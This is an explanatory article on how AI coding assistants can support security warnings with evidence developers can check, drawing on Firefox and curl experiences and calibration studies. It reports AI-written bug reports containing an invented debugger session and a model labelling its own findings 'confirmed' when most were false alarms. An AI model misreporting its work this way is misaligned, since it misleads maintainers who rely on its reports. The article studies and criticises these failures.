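# Backing security warnings with evidence a developer can check

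## What a security warning claims and what can support it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do or see something they should not. For example, a missing permission check on a web page can show one customer another customer's bills, and a mistake in handling an uploaded file can crash a server. Developers learn about vulnerabilities from colleagues who review their code, scanning tools, outside researchers and, increasingly, AI coding assistants, which are language models that read, write and run code on a developer's behalf. An assistant that suspects a vulnerability can tell the developer how sure it is, or it can provide evidence the developer can check independently, such as a failing test or a file that crashes the program.

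Someone then has to decide whether the reported flaw is real, how serious it is, and who should fix it when. Security teams call this work triage. They sort reports by severity, which is how much damage the flaw could do if someone used it, and they lose much of their time to false alarms, which are warnings about flaws that don't exist or can do no harm. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), three members of the Firefox browser team recall that a few months earlier AI-written bug reports were "mostly known for being unwanted slop". Anyone could easily prompt a model for a plausible problem, but maintainers were slow to answer each one because the work took time. With stronger models and a system that ran test cases to discard suspected flaws it could not reproduce, Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.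 Good reports also take work to handle, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

### How an assistant comes to notice a flaw

An assistant can come across a security flaw without being asked to look for one. Suppose a developer wants a button that exports invoices as a spreadsheet. The assistant first reads the existing code that fetches invoices, to match its style and reuse its functions, and that code may be missing a necessary check.

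This habit of reading the neighbouring files can also lead agents to copy vulnerabilities. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by giving coding agents the same C or C++ task in two versions of a real project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was more or less secure. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower in the less secure version, because the agents copied the flaw along with the style. Yet when the researchers asked the agents to review their own faulty code for bugs, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. An agent can therefore often recognise a flaw it has just reproduced, but will fail to mention it while working on another task.

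Older chat models were worse at volunteering a warning. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) put 300 programming questions from the forum Stack Overflow to Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3. All the questions included vulnerable code, and none mentioned security. GPT-4 did best, warning about 40% of the questions where human readers had already pointed out the danger on the forum. On questions without such comments, whose code the researchers had also disguised, no model warned more than 17% of the time. In one case, a developer asked why stray characters appeared at the end of each web address in a file. All three models solved the problem, but none mentioned that the same script turned off the check that it was connected to the genuine website. These models are several generations old, so their rates should not be applied to current assistants, but the later result of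 Sun and colleagues suggests that models still fail to mention flaws they can recognise.

According to *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one the user asked about, but not necessarily fix them. The developer must then decide how to respond to a warning about code they had not been thinking about.

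### An invoicing service with three suspected flaws

Suppose a few hundred businesses have accounts on a small web service for invoices. Each can search its own invoices, download them and attach documents such as delivery notes. An assistant working on the service's spreadsheet button reads the code and suspects three flaws.

The search page pastes whatever the user types into a database query, written in a language called SQL. The query might select all invoices that belong to this account and have the customer name 'Smith'. The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. If a user searches for O'Reilly, the apostrophe acts as a closing quotation mark, so the database takes the name to be "O" and tries to read the rest as part of the instruction. That search produces an error message, but an attacker can choose text that changes what the query does, and may be able to read, change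 or delete data. This is called SQL injection, and it is listed as MITRE's *CWE-89* in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The usual remedy is a parameterised query, which keeps the user's text separate from the instruction, so the database never reads that text as SQL.

The invoice download checks that the user has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to them. The website shows each business links only to its own invoices, but a user can reach another business's invoice by changing the invoice number in the web address. The worked example in MITRE's *CWE-639* is also an invoice lookup. Its query is properly parameterised, which protects against SQL injection but doesn't check who owns the invoice. People can overlook this kind of flaw too. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers who use AI assistants, only two participants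 across 14 coding sessions caught a security problem that nobody had pointed out to them. One of them noticed that the assistant's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit the request and overwrite someone else's profile.

The attachment parser, which unpacks uploaded documents, may read past the end of its buffer, the block of memory set aside for the data. Each attachment starts with a number that gives its length, and the parser reads that many bytes without checking the number against the size of the file. If the number is too large, the parser also reads whatever comes next in memory. MITRE's *CWE-125* lists the possible results as a crash, a leak of secrets such as encryption keys, or something that "varies by context". The Heartbleed bug was a mistake of this sort, in which an inconsistent length led a program to send back memory it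 should have kept private.

### Three claims in one warning

A security warning makes three claims: that the flaw is in the code, that an attacker can reach it, and that harm follows. These are easy to confuse because the word "vulnerability" seems to cover all three. Most of the definitions in the *vulnerability* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary describe a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger, which leaves open whether anyone is in a position to do so. The engineering society IEEE notes that a vulnerability does no harm by itself; harm also requires a capable attacker and a way to reach the vulnerability.

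Each claim can fail while the assistant is right about the others. For the invoicing service, these facts would be enough:

| Suspected flaw | There is no flaw if | No attacker can reach it if | Little harm follows if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | the query function turns the text into a parameter before it contacts the database | only the operator's own staff can open the page | the page's database login can read nothing that the searcher may not see anyway |
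| Invoice download | a layer in front of the function compares the invoice's owner with the logged-in user | invoice numbers are long random strings that an outsider has no way to learn | the businesses publish these invoices anyway |
| Attachment parser | the upload code has already rejected files with a false length | the parser only receives files that the service itself wrote | the bad read ends one request with an error and returns no memory to the user |

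Separating these claims matters when a warning includes a probability. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the download lacks an ownership check, a 70% chance that an attacker can reach the download if the check is missing, and a 60% chance of real harm if both are true. The probability that the whole warning holds is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 38%. If an assistant reports "90%", the developer may read it as the chance of a break-in when it refers only to the missing check.

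The facts that settle the three claims also come from different places. Whether the flaw exists is mostly a question about the code, which the assistant has, unless the answer depends on an unwritten rule, such as which colleagues may see each other's invoices. Whether an attacker can reach the flaw depends partly on the code. *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (Kanchi, Zang and colleagues, 2026) studies applications that use a library with a known flaw and sets two conditions for an attack: the application must call the faulty function, and that call must lie on a path from one of the application's public entry points. An assistant can look for such a path by reading the code, but it can't tell from the code alone whether a firewall protects the live service or who gets an account.

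Harm is the hardest of the three to judge from the code, because it depends on what the data is worth and what other defences are in place. Mozilla largely settles this by policy. It rates a bug as high severity based on symptoms, such as an out-of-bounds memory error, and assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort. Mozilla says that a high rating does not imply a practical exploit, because in most cases a single such bug is not enough to compromise Firefox, which confines the code that handles web pages. The scale also mixes harm with reachability. A bug that would otherwise rate as high drops to moderate if the victim has to take unusual and complex steps to trigger it, even though the damage may be the same. A developer who sees only "moderate" therefore cannot tell whether the bug is less harmful or harder to trigger.

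The content of assistants' warnings also does not match the claims one to one. Sajadi and colleagues sorted this content into causes, possible exploits and fixes. Causes relate to the flaw, and possible exploits relate to reachability and harm. Suggested fixes relate to none of the claims, since an assistant can propose a fix for code that has no flaw. In 102 public conversations between developers and ChatGPT that touched on security, ChatGPT raised the subject first in 69, and most of those mentions were broad advice to keep security in mind. Such advice cannot be a false alarm because it contains no claim about the code at hand.

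### What an assistant can offer in support

Developers often ask for evidence they can run before they act on a report. An assistant can offer six kinds of support, roughly ordered by how much of the warning each lets a developer check.

*Stated confidence* is how likely the assistant says it is to be right, in words or as a number. It can refer to any of the three claims or to all of them, and it gives the developer nothing to inspect. It is still a standard part of a warning. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), the reviewing agents report their confidence alongside an explanation and the bug's location, type and severity.

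A *traced data flow* lists the steps in the code that carry input from a source, where outside input enters the program, to a sink, an operation that does harm if the input reaches it unchecked. On the search page, the trace would run from the search box through the function that builds the query to the database call, and the developer could open each file to follow the path. The trace can help support the claim that the flaw exists and, as far as the code determines reachability, the claim that it is reachable.

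A *failing test* is an automated test that checks a security rule and fails because the code breaks it. For the invoice download, the test logs in as one business, requests another business's invoice and passes only if the service refuses. The service delivers the invoice, so the test fails. This supports the claim that the flaw exists, provided the service is meant to follow the rule. It also supports reachability if the test uses the same web address as a real customer.

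A *reproducing input* is a file, request or value that triggers the fault every time someone supplies it. For the parser, it would be a small attachment with a false length, ideally run under a runtime checker such as AddressSanitizer, which stops a program and reports the error when it misuses memory. The input shows that the fault is real. If it goes in through the upload page rather than straight into the parser, it also shows that a customer can reach the fault. An assistant's failure to produce such an input does not show that the code is safe. Kanchi and colleagues had an agent trace paths to library flaws and then write a test for each. Of its 158 paths, 152 were correct, but only 84 of the 152 tests triggered the flaw.

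An *exploit sketch* describes how an attack would proceed, without the code that carries it out. A sketch for the download might describe a customer changing the invoice number in the web address, receiving a competitor's invoice and learning what the competitor charges. Because a developer can't run it, a sketch is weaker proof that the fault occurs than a reproducing input. It comes later in the order because it describes the harm and the steps an attacker needs to cause it, and a developer who knows the business can dispute any of them.

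A *working exploit* is code that uses a flaw to achieve an attacker's goal. *Proof of concept* is a looser term for any code or input that shows someone can trigger a flaw, from a harmless input to a complete attack. A working exploit supports all three claims, but only for the system on which it ran. If it pulls every invoice out of a test copy on the developer's laptop, the developer still has to find out whether the live service exposes the same page and gives it the same database login.

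## How developers respond to warnings with and without evidence

Developers reject many warnings that are technically correct. A failing test or an exploit only helps if it addresses the developer's reason for rejecting the warning. Zhang, Kabir and colleagues (2022) collected such reasons in *Automatic Detection of Java Cryptographic API Misuses* by sending warnings to open-source projects and sorting the replies.

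### Fifty-seven warnings about cryptography

The warnings concerned the functions that Java programs call to encrypt data, create keys and set up secure connections. Programmers can easily use these functions unsafely, for example by choosing an outdated algorithm or a short key, and several scanning tools look for such mistakes. The researchers ran these tools on 200 projects of the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many popular open-source programs. They checked a sample of the results by hand, threw out the false alarms and chose 57 cases. For each case they opened a pull request, a proposed change that a project's developers can accept or decline. Each request gave the location of the mistake, explained the danger, cited one or two entries from MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses and included the tool's advice for fixing the mistake. None of the requests included an attack on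 the project's own code.

Developers welcomed 17 of the pull requests, rejected 30 and left 10 unanswered. They eventually accepted only nine of the 17. In the other eight cases, they believed the warning but couldn't act on it because the advice was incomplete or the repair was too complicated. For instance, one tool recommended a safer encryption setting without mentioning that the setting needs an extra starting value. A developer who followed that advice exactly would have had a program that fails when it runs. An exploit would not have helped these developers, who needed a complete fix.

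Only four of the 30 rejections came from developers who wanted to see an attack. The researchers had told one project that its RSA encryption key was too short. The developers replied that they "were unable to identify any security impact" and invited a new report with an exploit. A demonstration might well have changed the outcome in these four cases, but it may be hard to provide. A key is too short if someone with enough computing power could break it, and a reporter can be right about that without having that much computing power. Pointing to a key of the same length that someone else has broken might be the best available substitute.

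Another ten rejections concerned code that the projects did not ship, such as archived files and automated tests. Some of the test code deliberately accepted every connection without checking who was at the other end. An exploit against that code would have worked, but the developers would still have been right to reject the warning, because attackers can't reach code that isn't in the product. An assistant that tried to attack the released product instead would have found that the faulty code wasn't there, and could have dropped the warning before it reached the developers.

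In the remaining 16 cases, developers said the code had nothing to do with security. Many of these cases concerned hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint. MD5, an outdated hash function, is unsafe for purposes such as digital signatures because people can construct two different inputs with the same fingerprint. The database project Phoenix used it to check whether the columns in two tables matched. A reporter could have demonstrated MD5's weakness by producing two such inputs, but this would not have shown that anyone could gain by fooling the comparison. A reporter could have demonstrated actual harm only if the developers had misjudged how their own code was used, and in that case a demonstration would probably have been the quickest way to convince them.

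If the developers' stated reasons were their real ones, demonstrations would have raised the number of welcome pull requests from 17 to 21 at most, not counting the ten that nobody answered. This estimate is rough because a busy developer may give whichever reason closes the request fastest, and the study had no comparison group that received exploits with the same warnings. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommend that future tools generate attacks tailored to each project. The developers' replies better support another of the paper's recommendations, that tools should skip test code and check whether the surrounding code serves any security purpose.

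Maintainers had raised the same objection in an earlier study. For *Java Cryptography Uses in the Wild* (2020), Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and Nierstrasz reported similar mistakes to the maintainers of 216 projects and received 140 replies. In 46 replies, maintainers disagreed because of the context in which the code ran. Maintainers of 32 projects wanted clarification, and a few asked how anyone could exploit the mistake in practice. Only seven promised a fix.

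Maintainers of another 17 projects invited the researchers to send a pull request. One of them wrote: "I'm not sure if I understand the problem. I am not a cryptologist." Hazhirpasand and colleagues worry that such maintainers would accept a change blindly, even one that weakened their security. Some developers accept a fix because they can't judge it, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that a warning was convincing.

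### What security teams report

Corporate security staff describe a much stronger demand for proof. *The Trust Gap Behind the AI Coding Boom* (Benson, 2026) reports a survey of 200 security practitioners in North America and Western Europe, all at organisations with more than 500 employees that use AI-assisted coding. Two thirds said they spend more than half their working week validating and reproducing findings by hand. When asked what causes this work, 59% said they must prove that a flaw is exploitable in their own environment before anyone takes notice, and 54% said developers won't act without hard evidence.

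ProjectDiscovery, the security company that commissioned the survey, sells a product called Neo that it says was designed for this problem, which is a good reason to treat the percentages with caution. The survey also asked security staff how developers behave, rather than asking the developers who supposedly ignore them.

Even without these problems, the 54% would not contradict the four rejections in 30. Zhang and colleagues counted the reasons for rejecting particular warnings, while the survey counted people who recognise a problem in their work. A practitioner who deals with hundreds of findings a year might remember a handful of arguments and report that developers demand proof. The settings also differ. In a large company, one team often finds the flaw and must persuade another team to fix it, whereas the maintainers of a small open-source project may do both jobs.

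### Firefox and the unchecked crashes

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of evidence persuading developers. In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic used its Claude Opus 4.6 model to look for flaws in Firefox, starting with the component that runs JavaScript from web pages. After 20 minutes, the model reported a serious memory error. One researcher confirmed it on a separate virtual machine running the latest Firefox, and two colleagues confirmed it again. They then sent Mozilla a description and a proposed patch. By then, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser.

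A Mozilla researcher contacted Anthropic's team while it was still working through these crashes. After seeing a few more bugs that the team had checked by hand, Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each case, even if some of the crashes had no bearing on security. Anthropic submitted 112 reports in total, including 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity.

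Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* says that scepticism about AI-assisted bug reports "is earned", but that these reports were different because they included minimal test cases that let its security team quickly verify and reproduce each problem. A minimal test case is an input cut down to the part that triggers the fault, so an engineer doesn't have to search a large file for the few lines that matter. Mozilla's engineers began to put fixes into the code within hours. According to Ben Asher and colleagues, the Firefox team said that the minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches were key to trusting the results.

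Mozilla was willing to take bulk reports that Anthropic had not checked one by one, but they still came with evidence, in the form of crashing inputs that Mozilla's engineers could run. Having someone at Anthropic look at each report first adds little when the recipient can run the test and knows the browser better than the sender does. Mozilla was also better placed to decide which crashes mattered for security, and it already rated memory errors by their symptoms without requiring proof of an attack. It did not wait for working exploits either, and when Anthropic later asked Claude to write some, the model succeeded with only two of the bugs.

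This arrangement may not suit a project with one or two volunteers. Mozilla has a security team with long experience of sorting crashes. It had also talked with the researchers and seen some carefully checked reports before it asked for the rest, so it had other reasons to trust them besides the evidence. Both companies were describing a successful partnership in public, and neither account compares these reports with a similar set that lacked test cases. The engineers' judgement still deserves weight because they did the triage, but it doesn't establish how much each component contributed. The patches may have saved more time than the proofs of concept, or the test cases alone may have been enough.

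### curl's years of good and bad reports

curl is a free tool and software library for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually frank figures about the security reports the project receives. In April 2019 curl began paying rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities, an arrangement known as a bug bounty, through a reporting platform called HackerOne. Six years later, Stenberg posted a count under his online name, bagder. Of 520 reports, 78 had identified real vulnerabilities, which is 15%. Another 104 had identified bugs that weren't vulnerabilities.

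In 2025 the share of curl's vulnerability reports that were confirmed fell below 5%, as people submitted many AI-written reports of nonexistent problems. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the rewards would stop on 31 January 2026, in "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". The project also left HackerOne for GitHub, but found GitHub inadequate and returned in March. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that 15–16% of reports since then had been confirmed as vulnerabilities, and that many more of the rest identified genuine bugs.

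The most obvious explanation is better AI models, and Stenberg favours it. In *New problem*, an April 2026 article in the Swedish electronics publication Elektroniktidningen, he says that the tools have improved and that HackerOne did "basically nothing new" to account for the change. In an informal poll, more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, Python and Wireshark, told him that they had seen the same trend. The poll is weak evidence of how common the trend is. But it is unlikely that all these projects stopped paying rewards at the same time, so the end of curl's bounty was probably not the main cause.

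Ending the rewards could still have helped by discouraging people who submitted guesses in the hope of being paid, but the total number of reports isn't enough to tell whether it did. According to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, curl received a report about every 50 hours in 2025 and about one a day by the following April. If money had been the main attraction, the number should have fallen. But the people who sent junk for money may have left while a larger number of people with better tools took their place.

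Better evidence is the third possible explanation. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that reports now often include good reproducers, which are inputs that trigger the reported flaw. Producing one used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work, but he says it is now "just a prompt or two". Reproducers could raise the confirmation rate by helping maintainers recognise real flaws. They could also raise it if a reporter's AI tool tries to trigger each suspected flaw and reports only those it can trigger.

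The figures from curl can't separate this effect from the improvement in models, because better models made good reproducers easy to produce. The confirmation rates also combine reports that had reproducers with reports that didn't. Comparing the two groups within the same few months would be more informative, although more careful reporters might have been more likely to include reproducers.

The bad reports of 2025 also included supposed evidence. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg dissects one that named a nonexistent function and showed output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The debugger session was invented, and the crash it described does not happen. A pasted transcript, however technical it looks, is just the reporter's claim about what happened. The maintainers could check it only by trying to reproduce the crash.

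### Forty-five reproducers, five vulnerabilities

curl had signed up for OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. In November 2026, the project received a single email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The findings came with reproducers and, in many cases, patches.

The curl team concluded that 41 of the 45 findings identified real problems, but only five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The team classed the other 36 as "just a bug". Of the remaining four findings, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its recommended patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The 11% confirmation rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 15–16%, because the team had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities. Even so, 80% of the findings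 were ordinary bugs, compared with an average of about 43% earlier in the year.

The reproducers seem to have been good evidence that something was wrong with the code, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could do harm with it. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He thought it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

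Mozilla had been delighted with a batch of 112 reports, 90 of which were ordinary bugs, almost exactly the same share as in curl's batch. Part of the explanation is that the reports revealed 14 high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox and none in curl. But Mozilla had also asked for crashes, knowing that some would be harmless, whereas curl received 45 findings labelled as vulnerabilities. Its security experts had to examine every one to find out that most of them weren't. Accurate labels would have spared them some of that work, even with the same evidence.

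### Why better reports can take longer

Good evidence probably speeds up triage of any particular flaw, but the curl team's experience shows why the average triage time can still rise. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg described a team of seven maintainers who usually gave a first response within an hour. They dismissed most reports quickly, but assessment could take from hours to several days. In slides a year later, Stenberg still put the work at "hours to days per issue" and added that "higher quality reports take more time".

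Maintainers can quickly reject a report about a function that doesn't exist. A real bug in an obscure part of the code takes much more thought, because someone has to work out whether an attacker could trigger it and what would happen next. Stenberg also complains that reports now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves, and he would rather see a short paragraph written by a human before the full text. A team that replaced its junk reports with well-supported ones could therefore see its average triage time rise, even though it was spending that time on problems worth investigating. The workload also grows with the number of reports, and in May 2026 Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* put the rate of incoming reports at four to five times that of 2024.

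Checking security findings can easily cost more than producing them. Stenberg quotes an example from the vendor Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, triage would cost $128,000. The half hour is an assumption, and the company has its own products to sell, but on these figures a reproducer that cut each check from 30 minutes to 20 would save more than $40,000.

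### Reproducers and repair times

Large collections of automated bug reports give a more statistical view. Many of these reports come from fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and keeps those that make it fail. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source projects and sends the developers a report with the failing input attached. It usually ignores "flaky" faults, which the input triggers only some of the time, but reports them if they occur very often.

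Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, examined 23,907 bugs in 316 projects. Developers had left 86% of the flaky bugs, which they couldn't reliably reproduce, unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. This is the largest difference between the two kinds of bug in any of these studies. Developers also took longer to fix the flaky bugs that they did fix.

Some of the gap must have other causes. Flaky bugs were more often timeouts, in which a program takes too long to finish. Developers may care less about timeouts, but that can explain little of the gap, since they left only 21% of the reliably reproducible ones unfixed. More importantly, some flaky bugs may not be faults in the software. A program can time out because a resource it needed was temporarily unavailable, in which case the developers were right to leave the code alone.

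The researchers' counting method could also have widened the gap. They identified some flaky bugs from comments such as "can't reproduce", which developers write after trying and failing to reproduce a bug. They also counted a bug as fixed only if OSS-Fuzz had verified the fix, which is harder when the original input triggers the bug only occasionally. The result is consistent with reliable reproducers helping developers fix bugs, but it doesn't show how much of the difference they cause.

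Developers who receive OSS-Fuzz reports tend to act fast. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller and Meyers, 2023) analysed 44,102 issues and found that bugs remained unaddressed for a median of two days after detection. Most OSS-Fuzz reports include an input that reliably reproduces the bug, which may contribute to this speed, but the developers' motivation may too. Their projects had chosen to join the service and had written the code that connects their software to it, so these developers are probably keener than average to fix what it finds.

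Repairs to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, take longer. Another Google system, syzbot, fuzzes the kernel around the clock. In *SoK: From Crash to Patch*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) studied 6,946 syzbot bugs that developers had fixed. Among bugs that depend on the timing of several operations running at once, 44.7% had no reproducer, compared with 22.4% of the rest. Kernel developers therefore fixed more than 1,500 bugs without a reproducer, so one isn't essential for a fix. The study can't show whether a reproducer makes a fix more likely, because it covered only fixed bugs.

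Bai and colleagues also found that some crashes occur far from the mistake that causes them. When the fix belonged in a different part of the kernel from the crash, developers took a median of 55 days, compared with 33 days for other bugs. A reproducing input shows an engineer that the program fails and where, but the engineer may still have to find the cause. A traced data flow or a good candidate patch could help with that.

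Fix times depend on much more than the report. *Empirical Notes on the Interaction Between Continuous Kernel Fuzzing and Development* (2019) tested whether bug type, code review or additional testing could explain how long Linux repairs took. None explained it well, and the only weak signal came from the number of files developers had to change. Fixes took two days in OSS-Fuzz projects and several weeks in the kernel, but that gap is also hard to attribute to reproducers, since most reports in both collections have them.

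None of these sources isolates the effect of evidence on developers' trust or on the speed of triage. An experiment could test this by giving developers the same suspected flaws and randomly assigning whether each warning included a stated confidence, a traced data flow or a failing test. It would need to include some false alarms and record whether developers judged each warning correctly, as well as how long they took. Otherwise, evidence that persuaded developers to accept every warning would look like a success.

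## What a stated level of confidence is worth

An assistant can attach "probably", "high confidence" or "90%" to any warning. The phrase is just as easy to write whether the assistant has followed the flaw through six files or only glanced at a function's name. A failing test is harder to produce without investigating, because the program has to misbehave before the test fails. Stated confidence is useful only if it tends to be higher when the assistant is right, and a developer can't tell whether it does from a single warning.

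### Where the number comes from

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability and usually picks one of the more likely ones. It produces the "90%" in a warning the same way. The number can still be informative because what the model has read about the code influences which token it picks, but habits of phrasing also influence that choice. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, cites research in which models tended to sound helpful and decisive rather than express doubt. It also cites a 2023 experiment by Harsha and colleagues in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

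Token probabilities, an alternative to stated confidence, measure how predictable the wording is. A model can assign a probability close to 1 to "check" after "missing ownership" and still have little basis for writing the sentence. In *Asking Is Not Enough*, Kim and Kang (2026) question treating either token probabilities or a model's verbal estimate as a direct readout of its uncertainty.

Another approach is to run the assistant several times and count how often it reports the same flaw. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ten times on 20 open-source projects and compared its findings with the bugs that maintainers fixed over 18 months. On average, only 57% of the findings from one run appeared in another. Findings that appeared in all ten runs matched a maintainer's fix 10.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% for findings from a single run. Most of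 the unmatched findings were probably real too, since evaluators judged 85% of the tested models' findings valid. Repetition was therefore a modest sign that maintainers would fix a bug, but it doesn't prove that the bug is real, because a model can misunderstand the code in the same way on every run.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, had each model recheck its own findings in a separate session and label them as true, false, already fixed or uncertain. They used this step to filter out bad findings but did not treat it as independent proof, and they required a working demonstration before reporting a finding to maintainers.

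A report's style is no longer much help either. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), in the past a well-written report often reflected careful analysis and reproducible findings. Inexperienced reporters can now generate text that follows all the conventions, so a confident tone and the right headings don't show that anyone did the analysis.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl

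In May 2026 curl's security team had the chance to check one such label against its own judgement. Stenberg recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it was then releasing only to selected organisations. He accepted but never received access, so someone who already had the model scanned curl for him. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and the report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

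Stenberg found the word "confirmed" a little amusing, since the AI had confirmed the findings itself. The security team spent several hours on the five findings, accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already described.

According to the report's note on method, several instances of the model read files in parallel, and the main session then rechecked every suspected flaw by inspecting the source code. "Confirmed" therefore meant that the model had read the code a second time. Running the code might not have exposed the three false alarms, because a test would presumably have reproduced the documented behaviour. The model needed to compare its findings with the documentation.

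Five findings are too few to establish how often "confirmed" is right, but they can rule out some rates. If each finding independently had a 90% chance of being a vulnerability, only about one scan in 2,000 would have one or no vulnerabilities among its five findings. The three false alarms came from the same kind of mistake, so the findings may not have been independent, but 90% is still hard to reconcile with the result.

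The report was much more accurate about the roughly twenty other bugs it described but did not call vulnerabilities. Stenberg found "barely any false positives" among them. The model was apparently good at recognising faulty code and worse at judging whether the fault mattered for security.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that turn out true. An assistant is perfectly calibrated if 90% of the warnings it marks "90%" are right, 60% of those it marks "60%" are right, and so on. To measure this, someone has to collect a set of warnings, find out which were right, and group them into bands of similar confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of warnings in each band:

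ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

N is the total number of warnings and n_b is the number in band b. Accuracy_b is the share of that band's warnings that are right, confidence_b is their average stated confidence, and Σ means the sum over all bands. A perfectly calibrated assistant has an ECE of zero.

Suppose an assistant has issued 100 warnings about the invoicing service and similar programs, and developers have investigated them all:

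| Band | Warnings | Average stated confidence | Warnings that were right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 90% | 30 | 60% | 30 points |
| Medium | 30 | 60% | 12 | 40% | 20 points |
| Low | 20 | 20% | 5 | 25% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 5, or 22 percentage points. The assistant's average stated confidence was 67%, but only 47% of its warnings were right. It was overconfident overall, although slightly underconfident in the low band.

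A scanner's expected calibration error (ECE) depends on what counts as a correct finding, so the figure means little unless that is specified. In curl's batch of 45 findings, Stenberg and his colleagues judged that 41 identified real problems and five identified vulnerabilities. If the scanner had stated 90% confidence in every finding, its ECE would have been about one percentage point for the claim that the code had a problem and 79 for the claim that it was vulnerable.

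An assistant can also have a low ECE without being useful. If the assistant in the table had given all 100 warnings a confidence of 47%, its ECE would have been zero, but developers couldn't have used those numbers to decide which warnings to check first. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The assistant in the table discriminates fairly well, even though its stated confidence is too high.

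A team with such records could correct the numbers by reading "90%" as 60%, "60%" as 40% and "20%" as 25%. The order of the warnings would stay the same. The team would need new records whenever it changed the model or moved to a different kind of code. It would also need many records, because with only five correct warnings out of 20, the low band's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

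### Measurements on code

In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026), Siddiq, Rahman and Santos asked three models to write programs for 100 security-sensitive tasks and estimate the probability that each program was secure. They then tested the programs, including by attacking them. GPT-4o-mini put the chance that its code was secure at about 60% on average, but only about 14% of its programs passed, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 46 points. The ECE was 41 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Estimates based on token probabilities were even less accurate, with an ECE of about 80 points for the two models that provided them. When the models patched known vulnerabilities in real projects with many files, the ECE of their stated estimates was about 70 points for all three.

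Some of this overconfidence may come from how the researchers asked and scored the question. The prompt told the model to assume that its program worked, but the researchers counted any program that failed its ordinary tests as insecure. A model could therefore be right that a broken program contained no vulnerability and still count as overconfident. Calibration on the 100 tasks improved when the researchers excluded programs that didn't work. The study measured how confident the model was that its own code was safe. A model that is too sure of its own code could be either too sure or too hesitant when it reports a flaw in someone else's.

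Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, studied judgements about existing code. They trained seven models to label C functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU as vulnerable or clean, and tested 13 ways of scoring the models' uncertainty. The ECE ranged from under 2 points to almost 49, depending on the model and the score. Standard corrections often reduced it to a few points, but the scores barely got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and confident mistakes remained. Rathnasuriya and Yang advise using uncorrected scores to rank predictions, not as probabilities. Even the best model labelled only 64% of the functions correctly. The figures don't carry over directly to assistants, because these models calculate a score instead of writing "90%" in a sentence.

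*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a possibly more relevant pattern in commercial chat models, which were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. If the same holds for security, a developer should trust "90%" less on a subtle question about who may see an invoice than on a textbook SQL injection. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more nuanced estimates, so newer assistants may be better calibrated than the older models that Siddiq and colleagues tested.

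### Ordering a queue

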